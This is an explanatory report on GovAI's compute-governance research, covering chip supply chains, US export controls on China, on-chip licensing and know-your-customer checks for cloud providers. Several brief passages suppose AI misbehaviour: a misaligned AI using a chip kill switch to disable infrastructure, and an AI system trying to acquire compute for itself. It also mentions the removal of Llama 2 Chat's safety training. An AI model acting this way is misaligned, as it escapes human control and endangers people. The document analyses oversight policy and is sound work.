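# GovAI's research on computing power, export controls and international AI governance

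## Why computing power can be governed

Compute governance is the use of computing power to govern artificial intelligence. Advanced AI systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a government that can monitor, ration or withhold those chips gains some influence over who builds such systems and on what terms. Much of the research on it comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Allan Dafoe founded at the University of Oxford in 2018 and which became an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI lists compute governance as one of the four questions that most of its research addresses.

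*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the case. Of its nineteen authors, four gave GovAI as an affiliation and five gave OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in how governments regulate AI. The rest came from Cambridge, Harvard, Toronto, Montreal and elsewhere. According to the title page, no author necessarily agrees with every claim. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's involvement may lead readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers, and call that suspicion "healthy".

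Compute means computing power, and also the hardware that supplies it. In GovAI's research, an AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor for AI work. The term excludes gaming cards and phone chips, even if they can run AI software. Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to fit vast amounts of data, and the compute used is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes far less compute per answer, but the total adds up when a popular model serves millions of people.

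An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain places or users without a licence. On 7 October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the machines and software China would need to make its own. It updated these rules on 17 October 2023. Sastry and colleagues cite the controls as evidence that compute governance already happens, but explicitly decline to call them wise or effective.

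### Compute and frontier AI

Their own argument has two steps: compute matters a great deal to the most capable ("frontier") systems, and governments can in practice control it.

Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Doubling every six months for thirteen years gives only 2²⁶, or about 67 million, so growth of 350 million-fold requires doubling about every five and a half months. Better chips explain little of the growth. The computation that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over thirteen years. The remaining factor of several million came mainly from developers spending more money on more chips.

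AI developers used more computing power because it improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task, such as predicting the next word, falls along a smooth and predictable curve as computing power, data and model size increase. The laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly. They also describe general models, and not every dangerous model is general. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The authors accept that governing computing power would work poorly against small specialised systems like this.

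### Four properties

The second step rests on four properties of compute.

Computing power is *detectable*, meaning that outsiders can notice large-scale use. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Even when outsiders find a large data centre, it may not be used for AI, since most run mainly other work, and satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

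Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once a researcher publishes it, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. But the holder of a chip may not be the person a government had in mind. Heim and colleagues wrote that the tens of thousands of chips needed for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". The claim about acquiring them now looks too strong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

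Computing power is *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Counting is easy with access to the hardware or the sales records and much harder without it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has to work from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The group converts every chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing specified peak speeds, and it warns that real performance can differ.

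Finally, compute has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few firms control the key steps and newcomers cannot enter quickly. In 2024 only ASML made the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts thought chipmakers could work without these machines, though considerably less efficiently, and a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip had appeared in Huawei phones in 2023.

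The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. The latest figures cover all contract chipmaking, so they are not comparable with that 90%, but they also show TSMC far ahead. Its share of this wider market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇元和, 2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. SMIC is gaining, but largely on parts for PCs, memory and the supporting chips around AI processors.

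Nvidia's share depends on whether one measures the chip market or total computing power. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues estimated that it had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. In August 2026 it still had about 90% of the AI accelerator market, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). Yet Epoch AI attributes only a little over 60% of total AI computing power to Nvidia chips, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The gap probably arises because Google designs its own chips and has kept most of them for its own data centres. A regulator who monitored only Nvidia would therefore miss more than a third of the total. Fabrication looks like a better point to monitor, since TSMC's advanced production lines make both Nvidia-style processors and custom AI chips.

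Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute on these properties against the other inputs to AI, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
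|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements, and some are open to dispute, but the overall ranking seems right. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Talent is hard to quantify, since citation scores are only a crude guide to who is a good researcher, and civil liberties rightly limit what governments may do to control it.

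### What governments could do with it

From the four properties the authors derive three abilities, or "capacities", that compute can give a government.

*Visibility* is the ability to see who develops and uses advanced AI. A data-centre operator, for example, knows how many chips a customer is using and how much internet traffic reaches them. Chips that serve a model to the public need constant traffic, while chips in a training run mostly read data stored nearby, so the operator can often distinguish serving from training without looking at the customer's work.

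*Allocation* is the ability to influence who can build which systems, and when. Governments can exercise it by providing compute as well as by denying it. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, provides compute to academics who could not afford it at market prices.

*Enforcement* is the ability to make sure rules are followed. A manufacturer might design chips that exchange data at high speed with only a small number of other chips, so that a buyer could run ordinary workloads but not assemble a giant training cluster. No such chip existed in 2024, and Sastry and colleagues call this class of hardware-based enforcement "highly speculative".

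Regulators in most industries concentrate on the finished product and its uses. GovAI researchers expect rules on the deployment of AI too, but argue that these would not protect against the most severe harms without rules on development. Regulators could not find every deployment, because a single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, and thieves or foreign states could steal the weights and run them beyond regulators' reach. Even a small deployment can do large damage. If a model helped one user design a pathogen, the harm would be done as soon as the design spread. A model could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any release. Training a frontier model takes a large and fairly conspicuous concentration of chips, which gives regulators a chance to intervene earlier.

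The paper also gives an example of this argument's limits. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 Chat after considerable safety work, and researchers then removed the safety training with $200 and one graphics processor. Oversight of the original training run would not have covered their work.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends exempting consumer graphics processors and other small-scale computing. People now conduct most of their private, working and political lives on computers, so general monitoring of computation would be a serious intrusion and would give a great deal of power to whoever did the monitoring. Most of the effort would also be wasted, since the paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

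A high threshold also exempts small users. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough cloud compute for 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) required reports, would cost at least $100 million. Their calculation is actually for the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that GPT-4 is thought to have needed. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $500 million, which strengthens their point that no hobbyist or university laboratory is anywhere near the threshold. The exemption assumes that consumer chips remain unsuitable for frontier training. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged training on huge numbers of scattered gaming cards technically infeasible, but they did not rule it out for the future.

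### Does compute still track capability?

The growth behind the first step has continued, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of compute in frontier training runs at four- to fivefold a year, a doubling every five to six months, which is about the same rate as before. Data on closed models are thin after early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is uncertain.

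Compute is a poor guide to who leads among the richest developers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although its laboratory DeepMind probably used less than half of that. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks by itself. Anthropic had reached the top two with substantially less compute than OpenAI. It seems that a developer needs an enormous number of chips to compete at all, but that beyond this point more chips do not reliably lead to a better model.

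China looks like a harder case. Its companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI describes freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek's as not far behind in quality. But 5% of a world total of around 20 million H100 equivalents is about a million, which is close to the low end of the estimate for Anthropic. The 5% figure also leaves out smuggled chips and the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. So a small share of the total can be enough to compete, at least if a few developers get most of it.

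Inference, the computation done when a model is used, complicates governance more. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that a developer can match a larger model by running many copies of a small one and choosing the best answer. They also reported that most AI compute went to inference; Amazon's cloud business put the figure at 90% of its own workload. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes inference as the fast-growing part of the market. This weakens any rule based only on training compute, because two models with identical training runs can perform differently if one owner uses far more compute on each answer. It weakens compute governance as a whole less, since large-scale inference also needs thousands of AI chips in data centres, and Chen reports that Nvidia's dominance is extending to inference too. But inference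 is easier to spread across locations, because one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips and an operator can place copies wherever there is room.

Efficiency gains also make compute harder to govern. Better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so many more companies will eventually be able to afford a capability that only a few can afford this year. The paper argues that the *frontier* will still be expensive, and therefore governable, for as long as extra compute keeps bringing worthwhile gains. That condition may become harder to meet. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's AI compute over the next few years. After that, fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If growth slows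 instead, followers would have more time to catch up.

Training across several sites mainly threatens detectability. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues treated it as a real possibility, because methods that need less communication between chips would let a developer split one run among smaller data centres. Two or three huge campuses are about as hard to hide as one, but hundreds of modest sites would be easier to hide. Even splitting a run between two large sites can get around a carelessly drafted rule. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second *in a single data centre*, which is roughly 100,000 H100 chips. A developer with 90,000 chips at each of two linked sites would have stayed under that limit at both, so such a rule would have to count all the sites that one developer uses for the same run.

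## Export controls as a way of allocating computing power

Export controls let a government decide whether some buyers get chips at all, whereas a reporting rule like the one in the 2023 executive order leaves developers free to buy as many as they can pay for. Sastry and colleagues therefore treat export controls as a form of allocation. They call it "negative redistribution", which means making it harder for particular countries, such as geopolitical rivals or states that fail to regulate AI, to acquire compute. They give more space to positive redistribution, which means getting compute to countries that have little. In a footnote, they add that export controls are arguably also partly a form of enforcement, because a government can use them to cut off actors that it expects to break rules or to punish those that already have.

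The US controls on China fit the enforcement label only loosely, because they depend mainly on who the buyer is. A Chinese laboratory with excellent safety practices faces the same ban as a careless one. The paper does not endorse the controls, and it reports much criticism of them. Chipmakers objected that their business depended on trade with China. China retaliated with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Some analysts doubted the United States was enforcing the rules well, and others thought it had acted too early and should have kept China reliant on suppliers in democracies.

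### Denial, conditions and limits

Denying chips to a country is a blunt instrument, as Sastry and colleagues put it, because it targets users instead of uses. Governments cannot reliably see how exported chips are used, so they have to guess in advance which buyers will do harm. A ban also blocks harmless work, including research that might have benefited the country imposing it. It raises tensions, costs chipmakers in democracies revenue, and can give researchers from certain backgrounds the impression that they are the target. It also encourages decoupling, the growth of a separate chip supply chain that no longer depends on the United States and its partners, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Chinese chipmakers instead.

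A government can instead make access conditional on conduct. The chips stay with a cloud company, and customers may rent them if they meet set requirements. A developer planning a large deployment might have to submit an audit of its model first, and the cloud company could quickly cut off the developer's access after a violation. The paper recommends that regulators set these conditions, since cloud companies have a financial incentive to approve customers.

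A government can also limit what a chip can do, whoever owns it. For example, the cap on connections between chips would stop a buyer from assembling a giant training cluster. The government would not need to judge the buyer, but the cap might also slow legitimate work that needs many connected chips.

US policy has used a crude version of this approach. Nvidia designed its H20 processor to stay within the performance limits for sales to China, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But limiting a chip's speed does not restrict what it is used for, and a buyer can make up part of the lost performance by connecting more chips.

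### A licence held on the chip

The more refined alternative in the 2024 paper would "digitise" the export control. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a small co-processor into each AI chip. The co-processor holds a cryptographically signed certificate that authorises the chip to run.
2. The certificate expires after a set period. A regulator decides whether to renew it, and the manufacturer could handle the administration.
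3. If the regulator changes the rules on permitted uses, the new rules reach the chip as an update to its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware.
4. If the certificate has expired or is not genuine, the chip slows down or stops working.

The main attraction is that the restriction applies wherever the chip ends up. A smuggled chip would stop working properly once its licence ran out, unless the smuggler could defeat the mechanism. A regulator could also approve more sales, because it could withdraw permission later.

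It is less clear that such a licence could distinguish good uses from bad ones. A chip receives only very low-level instructions, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that no mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI". A regulator could probably enforce a limit on who uses a chip, or on how much computation the chip performs, well before it could enforce a ban on a particular purpose.

The off switch would also be dangerous. Hackers, or even a misaligned AI system, might use it to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering people. A government could abuse it. The authors would therefore consider remote enforcement only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and mainly where a fast response matters. In its revised export rules, the US government asked for public comments on technical ways to stop buyers from combining large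 numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models.

The technology has advanced little since then. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews several designs for counting and limiting a chip's computation and finds no working prototypes. The cheapest option adapts performance counters already in Nvidia's H100, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so a capable adversary could probably tamper with them. Another design spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of its area but would each be physically exposed. A single guarded processor that checks everything entering and leaving the chip would be easier to protect, but would slow the chip by an unknown amount.

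Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. A programme that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. It would not cover the millions of chips already sold or the chips China makes for itself.

### Why controls delay a capability

Even perfectly enforced export controls would gradually stop limiting access to any given capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute it needs and banning hardware sales does not stop those algorithms from spreading.

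Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability to a third each year. Suppose also that the largest training run starts at 10²⁶ operations and grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate.

| Year | Operations needed to match the year-0 frontier | Largest frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
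| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

In this example, export controls limit a rival developer to training runs of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the frontier in year 0. The rival still reaches the year-0 frontier capability after about 2.1 years. By then the frontier developer uses more than 160 times as much compute per run as the rival, up from 10 times at the start, but the rival has the capability that the controls were meant to deny it.

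A complete freeze is also optimistic. If the rival's compute also grows fourfold a year, staying at a tenth of the frontier, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year (four times three) and it trails by only about 11 months. A hundredfold disadvantage would increase the lag to about 22 months. In this model, each further tenfold cut in a rival's compute adds the same delay, which suggests that very large hardware differences can produce fairly modest differences in time.

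The value of a delay depends on how people use it. If nobody builds defenses in the meantime, a one-year delay mostly postpones the problem by a year. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving defensive projects, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, priority access to powerful compute, so that protections exist before dangerous capabilities become cheap to obtain.

Compute also determines how widely a country can *use* AI, and this disadvantage doesn't erode in the same way. Lennart Heim, one of the 2024 paper's lead authors, made this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought the larger US stock of chips would still be a major economic and strategic advantage if the US used it well.

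### From a ban to licensed sales

Since 2025 the United States has repeatedly changed how much computing power it denies China. The Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher. It then loosened the controls further. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

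Almost 580,000 of the chips were Nvidia's, and the government allowed the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). A revenue share is hard to reconcile with any of the reasons for denial in the 2024 paper, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a dangerous sale safer.

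How many of these chips reached China is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Smugglers moved an estimated total of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, so US officials probably approved several times as many chips in six months as were smuggled in that whole year.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the recent policy changes could also shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI, doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the old gap corresponds to about six and a half years of progress and the new one to about two and a half.

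### The case that the controls work

The strongest evidence for the controls is how few chips China can make. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The full Epoch AI report behind this estimate forecasts 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output would equal only 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

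Export controls plausibly explain a good part of this. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects it to remain at a 5-nanometre-class process or worse until at least 2030. The tighter constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

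Huawei has done better than that by using foreign parts. A teardown of its best 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, showed processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of these parts in 2024 and 2025, and will probably exhaust the stockpile in 2026. Smuggling alone seems unlikely to let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

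*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) illustrates the shortage by estimating the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the campus's power capacity, and sales data to work out which chips the campus probably holds. The estimate is 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Most of its chips are 910Cs, so even this showcase of Chinese hardware probably depends heavily on Taiwanese and Korean components.

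Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to the export controls, but the controls are probably only part of the cause. TSMC and Nvidia were well ahead before 2022 and would presumably be ahead now without them. Even with this lag, 81,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume for H100s. That is ten times what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Huawei's less mature software would lower the total somewhat, but the chips could clearly still train a model as capable as the best of 2023.

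China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. In *AI*, a newsletter post of 29 November, Parekh (2026) says Chinese companies have stayed close behind the US frontier for two years, and puts the US lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Five American companies owned roughly 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies at the end of 2025, for which the illustrative model above would predict a lead of about a year.

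Part of the explanation may be that Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese compute. Parekh lists three American sources of help: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own (distillation). In November 2026 the US government and AI companies moved to block all three. A small gap up to that point shows that leaky controls did not keep Chinese models far behind, but it is much weaker evidence of what tighter controls would do.

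### The case that they speed up independence

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei nearly doubled its output of AI chips between 2025 and 2026. Huawei also no longer has to compete with Nvidia for customers at home. Its chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreats.

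Losing Chinese customers threatens more than Nvidia's revenue. Its software is a large part of its advantage, and Chinese alternatives improve as more engineers are forced to use them. Early results were poor. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. But Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes. The food-delivery company Meituan reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, an account that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If this continues, the United States could lose the leverage that made the controls possible, which any later scheme that depends on a shared supply chain would also need.

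This case has two problems. China was already pursuing independence before October 2022, as some of the analysts cited by Sastry and colleagues point out, so the controls can at most have accelerated the effort. A large market share also doesn't guarantee a large supply of compute. So far, Chinese firms have taken over Nvidia's share of the Chinese market much faster than they have replaced the chips it supplied. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand even in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

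US restrictions on selling chips to China give Huawei customers, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many of them it can serve. A government worried mainly about decoupling might therefore keep the restrictions on machines and sell some chips, to weaken demand for Chinese ones. However, this would give China more compute right away. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The approvals so far are well below that. But if the approved chips are on average about as powerful as an H100, delivering all of them would supply as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

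Haydn Belfield, another of the 2024 paper's lead authors, describes the controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips, in a passage that Ansari quoted in April 2026. The licences approved since December 2025 fit that description poorly, because they allow advanced chips to be sold to the country that the controls were meant to exclude.

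## Customer checks by cloud providers

The October 2022 export controls covered chips that crossed a border, but for four years a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's H100 could rent one over the internet. This was possible because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that export controls did not apply to cloud computing. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From November 2023 the controls did cover sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, as the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but not to rent them from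 a local data centre.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed addressing this gap by requiring compute providers to check their largest customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme requires a business to identify its customers and their owners, keep records and report high-risk cases. Banks have had such duties for decades.

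A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have gone further and banned all remote access from China. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban. They thought it would be hard to enforce, and that American cloud companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They also thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones. A buyer can combine many small chip purchases into one large cluster, but a cloud company can meter each customer's use and cut it off at any time.

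A customer that has finished training a model can download the weights and run the model elsewhere, so the provider has to identify a worrying customer and cut it off before the training run ends.

### The steps of the scheme

1. **Threshold.** The government sets a training compute threshold, a total number of operations above which the checks apply. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, which at the time only a handful of models would have reached. Regulators would lower the threshold as algorithms improved, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.
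2. **Monitoring.** The provider keeps a running total for each customer, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold without having completed the checks, the provider ends its access.
3. **Identity and ownership.** The customer supplies proof of incorporation and the names of its directors. It also identifies its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider compares all this with government registries. Egan and Heim add that the check should confirm that the customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tries to acquire compute for itself.
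4. **High-risk profiles.** The government describes the customers that worry it, and providers report any that match to the Commerce Department. Warning signs might include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the best current models needed.
5. **Restrictions.** Providers would need a licence to supply above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. The government could later require proof of safe development practices too.
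6. **Enforcement and review.** A new unit in the Commerce Department runs the scheme, fines providers for deliberate violations and can order them to stop serving a customer. It also revises the rules regularly with industry and outside experts.

### Counting operations

Egan and Heim expect cloud providers to have little trouble totalling a customer's operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour. But the number of operations in a chip-hour depends on how fully the chip is used. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, though chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30% utilisation, reaching the October 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 94 million chip-hours, or roughly 39,000 chips running for 100 days. At peak speed, it would take only 28 million chip-hours.

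The provider knows the chip-hours but may not know the utilisation, which depends on the customer's software, so the rule has to specify what utilisation to assume. If providers count at peak speed, a customer running at 30% will hit the threshold after only 3 × 10²⁵ actual operations. If they assume 30%, a skilled developer who achieves 45% will complete 10²⁶ operations in 62 million chip-hours, when the provider's count is at 67% of the threshold. That is past the first warning but short of the second. Counting at peak speed looks like the better choice, since an unnecessary identity check does little harm. Even then, the rule has to specify the number format, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

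A customer's total compute use also includes experiments and repeated attempts, which Egan and Heim estimate can bring it to between two and four times the compute in the final training run. A customer that has used 10²⁶ operations may therefore have trained a model with as little as 2.5 × 10²⁵.

### Splitting the work

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among four providers. Each provider counts 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold, so the run does not trigger even the 50% warning. By staying just below 50% at each provider, the developer could use almost twice the threshold amount of computing power unnoticed.

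Egan and Heim think few customers would manage to split a training run between providers to avoid a check. Customers have to order thousands of scarce chips in advance, usually through a sales team, and developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster. But a developer could split a run without connecting the sites by training for 25 days with one provider, saving the model and continuing with the next, copying only the saved files between them. The developer would still need about 39,000 chips at a time, and a sales team would notice an order that large. A second trigger, based on how many chips a customer rents at once, would catch this.

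Otherwise providers need to pool information. They would have to recognise the same customer under different names by comparing owners as well as company names, and somebody would have to add up the operations each provider had recorded for that customer. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance, and point out that both agencies have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest, but this would not add up the operations. It might be simpler for each provider to send its large totals to the Commerce Department, although officials would then hold a fairly complete record of who was training what size of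 model.

### What happened in banking

The banking precedent is mixed. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied properly. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. They split transactions across several days or accounts to avoid the reports banks had to file on transactions above $10,000 in a day. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. The four-provider example is the equivalent in computing. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should issue substantial fines early and reward employees who report violations.

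Shell companies were another problem, but Egan and Heim hoped that a rule due to start in January 2024 would make them less useful by requiring companies to disclose their real owners to the US Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so compute providers would now have to do more themselves to identify their customers' real owners.

Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Compliance should cost compute providers much less, because banks have to check millions of customers, while only a few companies train frontier models and those companies can afford the paperwork. Costs will stay low only if the compute threshold for checks is kept high. Training compute is growing several-fold a year, so the number of customers above a fixed threshold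 would rise quickly.

Money also moves across borders, and the Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to deal with this. The task force issues 40 recommendations, including customer checks, which member countries put into their own laws. It publishes lists of countries with inadequate safeguards and calls on members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them, but it has no police or inspectors who can enter a bank. In August 2023 its high-risk list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A separate organisation, the Egmont Group, connects 166 national financial intelligence units so they can share what they find.

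Egan and Heim propose a similar intergovernmental body for compute, which would align standards and share information about risky customers. Without one, a developer refused in one country could rent compute in another. They would begin with countries that host many data centres, including Japan and countries in Europe, which has about a quarter of the world total. The analogy with money laundering is helpful for understanding how such a body could work, but less so for understanding governments' motives. Most governments want to stop money laundering, whereas a government that hopes to attract AI companies may see lax checks as an advantage.

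### Privacy and competition

Some cloud customers have extremely valuable data and model designs, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's work. Egan and Heim reply that the scheme needs only information the provider already has, such as chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are connected. This is a good answer for the part of the scheme that measures computing use, but the rest is more intrusive than they suggest. It collects home addresses and dates of birth, and the possible warning signs include internet addresses and large data flows to a country of concern. A customer could also attract suspicion because a director works with a research institution in such a country.

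*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, develops the technical side of this reply. It argues that providers can use largely non-confidential information to estimate how much compute a job has consumed and whether the job is large-scale training or inference. It also proposes that providers, besides keeping records, secure the models on their servers, verify what customers claim about their work, and act against customers who break the rules. Verification is the hardest of these, because the size and type of a job do not reveal whether the model is for drug discovery or weapons design.

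The main objection about competition is that privacy-conscious customers will leave American providers for less regulated ones. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone for long, which is partly why they want international standards. They expect little damage in the short run because few customers would face the checks, and they note that Microsoft itself had proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

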